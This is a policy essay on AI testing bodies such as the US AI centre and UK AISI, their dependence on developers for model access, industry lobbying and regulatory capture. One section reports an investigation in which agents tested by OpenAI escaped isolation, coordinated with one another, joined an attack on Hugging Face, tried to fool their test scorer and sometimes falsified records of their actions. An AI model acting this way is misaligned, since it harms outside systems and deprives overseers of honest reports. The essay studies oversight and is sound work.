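The bill would give the centre a legal basis for roughly what it does now and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. FedScoop reports that he said it was too early to know the exact figure. Transformer's sources cite a House rule that caps new bills at an amount set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20 million.

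A law would make it much harder to abolish the centre or replace its mission. Lutnick could rewrite its purpose in a single statement, but changing a law requires the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the President. Even the September order on terminology covered only non-statutory documents. But a law would also make the mission's flaws harder to fix. If Congress wrote the 2025 tasks into law, a later government that disliked the instruction to oppose foreign regulation would have to persuade Congress to remove it.

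A legal mission alone would not have kept Burns in his job, because the administration could still choose and dismiss the director. A fixed term would offer more protection, although the Supreme Court has become less willing to let Congress limit the President's power to dismiss officials. A law would not guarantee funding either. Even if it authorised $20 million, the appropriations committees could keep providing $10 million, just as they underfunded the asteroid survey for years. By Hacker's reasoning, a tighter law would make conversion less likely but decay more likely.

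A second proposal is to move the centre out of NIST. The same bill calls for a study of this, and some legislators have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would keep the centre in Commerce but outside NIST, authorise $100 million, and have it license private auditors of AI models. Developers would have to hire an auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had not introduced that draft by early summer, and most Democrats objected to its limits on state AI laws.

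Moving the centre out of Commerce would not have prevented Burns's removal or the halt to publication in 2026. Commerce was not the main source of that pressure. The White House removed Burns, and Cairncross, who works there, helped order the halt. The secretaries of Energy, War and State also serve at the President's pleasure. The main argument for a move is that a department whose mission is economic growth may not welcome findings that a profitable product is dangerous. The Energy Department also has national security expertise and supercomputers. But in the War Department the centre would probably publish even less, and any move can disrupt an agency's work, as the stockpile's transfer to ASPR did.

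Congress could also turn Budd's request into a legal duty to publish. This would address the June halt most directly and let outsiders see when the government's decisions departed from the centre's advice. A missing report on a major model would be as easy for auditors to point out as NASA's missed asteroid deadline.

Such a duty would need an exception for dangerous details, and the exception could easily defeat the duty's purpose. The Action Plan asked the centre to publish its findings on Chinese propaganda "as appropriate", but those findings stopped appearing. A stronger duty would require the centre to publish a short summary of every evaluation within a set time and send the full report to the relevant committees of Congress. Officials who withheld a summary would have to tell the committees why.

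Even this would not stop officials from steering the centre away from awkward tests, because tests that are never run produce no results to publish. It could also make companies more reluctant to cooperate, since they give the centre access to unreleased models voluntarily and could withdraw it if they expected a damaging public report.

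## Reliance of AI testing bodies on the companies they test

The US AI centre can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and no federal law requires developers to agree. UK AISI is in the same position. Even if Congress ordered the US centre to publish every test result, the centre would have none to publish for unreleased models whose developers had not agreed to testing. Both bodies therefore depend on AI companies for access, somewhat as HHS depended on Emergent for anthrax vaccine.

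### What a tester needs

Most leading American developers keep their best models on computers they control and let outsiders use the models only over the internet. They therefore control nearly everything a test requires.

| What the tester needs | Who controls it | What the tester can do if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The model before release | The developer | Test it after release, when people may already be misusing it |
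| A version without safeguards | The developer | Try to get around the safeguards, which takes time and may understate the danger |
| Enough time | The developer, which sets the release date | Report incomplete results or finish after release |
| Internal records, such as training data and logs | The developer | Rely on the model's behaviour and the company's own account |
| Computing power | The developer for running its model, the tester for some of the analysis | Run fewer tests |
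| Staff who understand the system | Mostly the developer, which employs them | Work from documents, or train its own experts |

Testers want a version of the model without safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, they can't tell whether it is unable to or its safeguards blocked the answer. They need to know because a criminal who later gets around the safeguards will have access to any answer the model can give.

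Companies have good reason to be careful with such versions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed other incidents in which its models had reached the public internet during outside tests. In one, UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and was running a model with its cyber filters off to measure its underlying ability.

Longer tests tend to find more flaws because testers work by trial and error. Suppose a tester has a 5% chance each day of finding a particular flaw. The chance of finding it is 14% in three days, 30% in a week and 79% in thirty days. A company that shortens a test can make its model look safer without hiding anything.

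Models with published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are an exception. Testers need no permission to examine these models, because anyone can download one, run it and remove its safeguards. But by then everyone else can get the model too, and the developer still holds the records of how it trained the model.

### What the companies have agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the US AI centre in August 2024. The centre has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed as well. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the centre can evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies, which may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.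 The announcements set no minimum period for a test. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no explanation, Transformer reports.

The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The memoranda are not legally binding, so UK AISI's access is voluntary too.

In practice, testers have sometimes had good access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final release candidates. It named the American and British institutes among the organisations it worked with. OpenAI also says that its independent testing is open-ended and that outside teams use their own methods.

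In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the US centre's tests had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another technique to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI had also reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Free help of this kind gives a company a reason to keep cooperating.

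Most of the documented complaints about access come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and publishes much about its working arrangements. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had relatively little time to test o3 and a smaller model in 2025, and warned that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Later that year, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing models with published weights. Before publication, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft of a paper because it considered the draft confidential. METR had used the draft to discuss how OpenAI responded to one of METR's recommendations. METR removed the reference and did not change its conclusions.

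Neither case involved a public body, and companies may treat government testers better. But government testers publish less about their access, so outsiders would seldom learn that a test was late or incomplete.

### The federal testing framework

The June 2026 executive order made review of AI models before release voluntary and limited it to 30 days. An earlier draft would have required a 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate models, according to The Next Web. Trump rejected that draft on 21 May, worried that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

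Officials completed the framework for these reviews by the order's early August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). They showed it to selected companies but decided not to publish it, and Forlini (2026) described it as known only to a select group. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order did not require this secrecy. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classified the tests and the threshold for covering a model, but not the framework itself.

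Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes leaked parts of the framework. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition, and excludes open models. The government would keep the models it reviews in high-security environments and log who used them. Several officials, rather than one office, would take part in each review. Companies were told they should hand over versions close to the final product. Testing these versions makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

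Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public doesn't know which models it covers or which "trusted partners" get early access. If a company submitted a model for five days instead of thirty, outsiders couldn't identify a rule it had broken.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This is a fair criticism of how the government will judge models, but the companies still decide whether it can judge their models at all.

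### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn when a company opens its records. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' actions and private reasoning, as well as messages the agents had sent one another.

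OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents while it tested their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see from its own systems that something had broken in, but not why. The transcripts showed that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also falsified part of the record of their actions.

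More data improved the investigation considerably. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much more complete set. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was part of an agent's name.

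OpenAI still decided what the investigation covered. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed questions also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had recently argued that investigations should cover training, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

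The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. However, METR could disclose whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation, and it reported that OpenAI had not done so except where noted in the text.

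Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that METR took no payment for its investigation but accepted about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. The transcripts were too long for the three researchers to read, so they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. Some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. OpenAI also had to turn off filters that were blocking the analysis, and it raised the team's rate limit tenfold. The researchers warned that this reliance could weaken the investigation.

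METR also admitted that it knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. A public tester that relies on companies to grant access voluntarily has the same incentive to be tactful, even if no company asks it to be.

OpenAI went further in November 2026 and signed agreements with four organisations for longer assessments (announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms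 it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Why a second supplier does not help

A second anthrax vaccine would have let HHS reject Emergent's terms and buy elsewhere. But each AI developer is the only source of access to its own unreleased models. The US centre has agreements with five companies, yet it learns very little about Anthropic's model by testing OpenAI's. In the earlier bargaining formula, the tester's next-best option is to wait until the model is released. A company in a strong position can ask for shorter tests, narrower questions or a right to edit the report, instead of a higher price.

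Test results also expire, as vaccines do. BioThrax had a shelf life of three or four years, but a test result applies only to the version tested and loses much of its value when the developer changes the model. The tester therefore has to keep asking the developer for access, and each report it writes can affect whether the developer agrees the next time.

Emergent needed the government's orders, but AI companies sell mainly to other customers, so they would lose little money directly by ending the tests. Their incentives to cooperate are free expertise, the reassurance that tests give customers and the hope of avoiding stricter laws. Competition also helps, but only if the public knows which companies have refused, because a company that refuses will then stand out if its rivals accept.

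The government also has much stronger powers than the centre does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from distributing two models without a licence, and any developer that refuses a test must now consider that the same could happen to it. This makes the agreements less voluntary than they look. But the President's senior officials decide when to use those powers, and they may use them for reasons unrelated to testing, or decline to use them against a company they favour. If a developer gives the centre too little time for a test, the centre can't invoke them itself.

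### The 737 MAX precedent

Access alone doesn't guarantee independence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had extensive legal powers over aircraft makers for decades, yet it came to rely on Boeing's employees to check Boeing's work.

The FAA must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Congress lets the agency delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own engineers, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays them. For the 737 MAX, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

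Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA certification engineers told the inspector general that they had not known about the change. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA could not assess MCAS independently because it knew too little about the system and had been too little involved.

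According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the delegated programme, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 staff. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did delegated work reported feeling undue pressure. Some employees doing delegated work also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to an MCAS fault in a simulator, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

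An expert committee advising the transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020, concluding that the certification system was effective and had contributed to aviation's excellent safety record. The FAA could not have hired enough engineers to do all the work itself. When Congress reformed the system that December, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who do the delegated work and prohibited companies from interfering with that work.

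AI testers could easily repeat the mistake made with MCAS. A developer may keep training a model or give it new tools after the testers have seen it, and the testers won't know to ask for another test. The US centre is also in a weaker position than the FAA was before the crashes. The FAA could demand documents, refuse to approve the 737 MAX and take back delegated work, while the centre has no such authority to exercise or delegate. The FAA also had detailed standards for an acceptable aircraft, but there is still no agreed public standard for an acceptably safe AI model.

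### Access required by law

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed attempt to give a regulator the legal power to test AI models without the developer's permission. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, and can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to a model, including its source code. Under the Act's timetable, these powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

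The Act is less useful for testing before release. It generally exempts research and development on models that are not yet on the European market. The Commission can evaluate a model only to check compliance when documents are insufficient or to investigate serious risks, so the Act does not guarantee 30 days with every new model.

Laws in California and New York require large AI developers to disclose safety information, but don't give state officials a right to test unreleased models. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish their safety policies, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The maximum penalty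 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of the same company's sales. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar reporting duties.

Congress has stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent organisations. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

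The SAFE draft comes closest to ending the dependence, because an evaluator inside the company could see how a model changed and wouldn't need a new invitation each time. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and companies will probably have released several more generations of models by then. The draft also had only one Republican sponsor in early December.

### Computing power, pay and auditors

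Public computing power would help with part of the problem. The centre could analyse transcripts and run models with published weights, but it could not run a closed model, because the developer would still hold the weights. Public money could at least pay for computing that testers now accept as a gift. METR's six days of computing, at $400,000, would take under 3% of the US centre's budget of about $15 million. But one such investigation a month would take almost a third of the budget, and the company would still control the speed limits and filters.

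Higher pay would deal with the shortage of expert staff, though it would not oblige companies to hand over their records. The main federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI companies offer experienced researchers. The centre can afford roughly 43 specialists, and paying each of them another $200,000 a year would cost $8.6 million, more than half its budget. This could still be good value, because a few experts who know which records to request may learn more than a larger staff who don't.

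Licensed outside auditors could supply expertise that the government lacks. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitment is voluntary and has no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor that a company chooses, pays and can replace will be in a similar position to the Boeing engineers who checked Boeing's designs.

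A licence could reduce this conflict if the regulator assigned auditors to companies and set the minimum access that auditors must get. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors for the June order's tests. These centres don't rely on AI companies for money because their contracts restrict outside work, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Using them would add time and cost to each review, and under the present order they could examine an unreleased model only if its developer volunteered it.

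## AI industry influence on public oversight

AI companies can limit what a testing body learns because they control access to their models. They can also try to influence the body's budget, staff and the laws it works under, much as Emergent tried to influence what the stockpile bought. AI companies spend a lot of money on these efforts, but they don't all want the same things, and it is hard to tell how much effect they have had.

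### What policy experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. The experts included one current and one former congressional staffer, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewer showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

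| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the United States its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Funding laboratories that can't afford their own computing power |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding what is in a model's training data |
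| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to famous executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Agenda-setting came first because it works before anyone has drafted a bill. If officials already believe that they must choose between safety and beating China, a company doesn't need to argue against each new rule. The former congressional staffer said that companies also like to move an argument into the "technical weeds", where they know more than the other people involved.

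Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the outcome Stigler would have expected, in which companies use regulation to hold back competitors. One of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a single model could cost a billion dollars.

Most of the experts interviewed did not think that American AI policy was captured. Judging whether policy is captured requires a view of the public interest, and the experts didn't agree on one. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only one, preventing harm, came up in more than half of the interviews.

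The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the US AI centre had signed its first testing agreement. The counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how often it changed a decision. The study also excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, which avoided self-serving answers but left out the people who know best what the companies have asked for.

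### Later research

Companies have an advantage in knowledge as well as money. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, including dominant technology companies with interests of their own. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that these companies fund or employ many academic researchers, and warns that industries have delayed regulation by denying that a problem existed.

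Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies cited less technical evidence than other commenters did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were overwhelming officials with it. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or a civil society group cited nine or ten.

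Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies can control what regulators know through public comments alone. But a company whose chief executive can meet the President has less need to rely on citations to influence policy. Citations also don't measure persuasion, and some earlier studies that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses influenced final rules more than other commenters did.

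Birhane, Angius and colleagues call capture an emergency in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The list includes promoting AI without evidence and complaining that rules are unfair, which companies can do without changing any policy. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

Their results also depend heavily on which articles they read. They took 25 from a collection that researchers had compiled of articles about capture, and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The articles were also difficult to label. Two people labelled each one, and for 35 of the 100 they initially had no mechanism in common, though they later settled their differences by discussion.

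### Lobbying

Companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending, so these figures are fairly reliable. The table uses four summaries of the 2026 disclosures: Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (which cites the Financial Times), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

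| Who | Months of 2026 | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 technology companies and their trade associations | January to March | $20 million | Issue One |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | digi.no |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | digi.no |
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million | digi.no |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million | digi.no |
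| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | Gold |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | about $7.5 million | POGO |

The AI developers' spending is growing fastest. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would spend $30 million a year, three times the $10 million Congress gives the US AI centre.

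That comparison exaggerates the pressure on the centre, because the companies also lobby about data centres, export controls and government contracts. But the disclosures leave out the dinners, research grants and sponsored articles that Wei's experts described.

### Election spending

AI companies and their investors have spent more on elections than on lobbying. They mostly give through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

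The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

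The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Bores ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

The spending produced few visible victories in the November elections. Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races also lost. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

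The super PAC spending may still have had some effect. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes one aim of the industry super PACs as punishing legislators who push for state AI rules. A legislator who watched a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising might drop a bill without saying why. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where it could hardly change the result but might earn the winner's goodwill.

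### The revolving door

An agency that tests the most capable AI models needs people who know how companies build them, and most of those people have worked at one of a few companies. Without them, an agency may be unable to check a company's work for itself, as the FAA was with the 737 MAX. A former developer may know which records to request and how to recognize when a model is performing below its ability in tests.

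But such a person may also own shares in a former employer. An official with $1 million of shares would lose $20,000 if publishing a bad test report cut the share price by 2%. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances. One of Wei's interviewees said, however, that ethics offices review conflicts of interest in AI less rigorously than those in older industries because they don't know the AI industry well.

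Keeping staff out of decisions about their former employers can also exclude them from much of an agency's work. Collin Burns, whom the administration removed as the centre's director after four days, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. If he had recused himself from all decisions about them, he would have missed the tests of two of the five companies that have agreements with the centre.

The hope of a future job can also affect officials. In a 2018 study cited by Wei and colleagues, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. This is good evidence that the revolving door can bias decisions. Researchers could study this because patent examiners make thousands of similar decisions. The US AI centre has completed only dozens of evaluations and published some of them, so nobody outside could yet do the same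 study there.

The evidence about AI officials consists mostly of individual cases. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases in their 100 articles: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, the official still had a stake in a company while in office. The best-known case is Cédric O, a former French digital minister known for criticising the technology industry. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. His case, like Jerome Hauer's change of mind about anthrax vaccine, suggests that a job can change what someone argues for, but O lobbied after leaving government.

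There is also slight evidence against bias. The US centre found two serious security flaws in an OpenAI product while Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was the centre's head of AI safety. But OpenAI wanted to know about those flaws so that it could fix them. A finding that the company wanted to keep quiet would be a better test.

The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in 2024. Two said it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to grow once there were binding rules for former officials to interpret. An agency could reduce the risk by making new staff sell their shares and by delaying their return to the industry. Both measures would make it harder to recruit people who can already earn far more at a company.

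### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US centre, is not on the list.

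The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to work with an independent external auditor who would assess whether the controls work. Each company would also create a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. Some companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. He said he would consult the industry and then name someone to oversee it, and that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise. ABC News reported that, as of 8 November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Until it does, the only people certain to check a company's work are its own staff, its directors and an auditor it has chosen.

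Companies sometimes keep their voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public evidence to score companies on their promises to the Biden administration. For example, it gave Google credit for reporting safety evaluations, but found no sign that IBM had a lasting arrangement for telling the government about its Granite models, though IBM might have had a private one. Outsiders can check a promise to publish something much more easily than a promise to have good internal controls.

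The accord is a good example of agenda-setting, whether or not the companies intended it. In 2024 Wei's experts worried that voluntary commitments would become the starting point for regulation. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. If Congress does so, the companies' existing practices could become the legal standard. The former congressional staffer had said a large company might want this because its rivals would have to match what it already does, and it would avoid having to do more.

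The companies may not have talked Trump into self-regulation. Earlier the same day he had said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei, who has called for AI development to slow down, said at the event that the response to the risks was "still under discussion", so at least one signatory may have wanted more than the accord contains.

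### The influence of safety advocates

Some critics worry instead that people who fear AI catastrophes have too much influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said these advisers drew attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that strict licensing would help the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the same funders.

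Two months later Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were also helping to fund congressional staff who worked on AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites both investigations. In either case, a staffer who depends on outside money may hesitate to contradict the funder. One of Wei's interviewees said that some government roles would have no funding without such donors.

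Safety advocates now have substantial funding of their own. Public First outspent its opponents by nearly two to one in the Bores race. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is wrong about elections but closer to the truth about lobbying. Industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues.

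Capture usually means influence by an industry seeking profit, which a foundation is not. But the public could still lose if a foundation pushed an agency toward the wrong risks, so the charge deserves the same test. The advocates failed to protect the US centre's original mission, which the Trump administration rewrote in 2025. But both the American and British bodies now concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons instead of bias, which is roughly the order of priorities the critics complained about. This shift is weak evidence of the advocates' influence, because national security officials had their own reasons to want it.

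Groups outside the AI industry could also try to steer an AI agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. A powerful regulator might protect them from competition, which would resemble Stigler's example of the railways more than anything the AI companies have asked for.

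### Has anyone proved capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a policy shift that harmed the public and that the industry deliberately helped cause. Four decisions from 2026 are the most plausible candidates.

| Decision | Who in the industry may have gained | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trump rejects a draft order for a 90-day review of new models (May) | Developers of the most capable models | Trump said it could dull America's edge in AI, an argument that companies also make |
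| Officials halt the US centre's reports on AI models (June) | Companies whose models did badly | The official reason was security, and press reports attribute the instruction to officials |
| The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models (June) | Perhaps Anthropic's rivals | Senior officials led the discussions, and business leaders tried to influence the outcome |
| The White House accepts self-policing (September) | The six companies, which avoided new binding rules | Trump and the vice president already preferred it |

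The rejected draft is the best candidate because it can be compared directly with what replaced it. A compulsory 90-day review became a voluntary one of up to 30 days. If testers have a 5% chance each day of finding a particular flaw, their chance of finding it falls from 99% over 90 days to 79% over 30. The longer review would also have delayed useful products by two more months, so people can reasonably disagree about which was better for the public. The larger gap is in the evidence that companies caused the change. Trump's stated reason matches what they had been telling officials for years, but he could have come to it without them.

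Several facts count against a general charge of capture. Two important measures, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, passed despite opposition from companies. The US government has blocked a leading company's products, which a captured government would be unlikely to do. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support.

None of these facts is decisive. A company that fails to stop a law can still weaken its details, and Birhane and colleagues report that the code of practice under the EU AI Act became weaker with each draft. OpenAI's request may reflect a sincere wish for better testing, but a voluntary testing body also gives companies free expertise and a reason to argue that stricter laws are unnecessary. Disagreement among companies makes it harder for the whole industry to capture an agency, but one company could still do so at its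 rivals' expense.

Carpenter and Moss's test may also miss influence that was there from the start. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business doesn't need to capture AI regulations because it created them. If companies help write the first version of a rule, critics have no earlier, better version to compare it with, so they would have to compare it with what independent experts proposed at the time.

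No public record shows staff at the US centre reaching an unfavourable conclusion, a company contacting the White House about it, and officials then softening the conclusion without a technical reason. Such a record would be strong evidence of capture, and without one the charge remains unproved. But its absence is only weak evidence against capture, because the centre keeps most of its findings on American models secret and informal requests from the White House leave little trace. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that the centre is captured, and thinks capture would have produced public proof by now only 20% of the time, should lower that estimate to about 44%.
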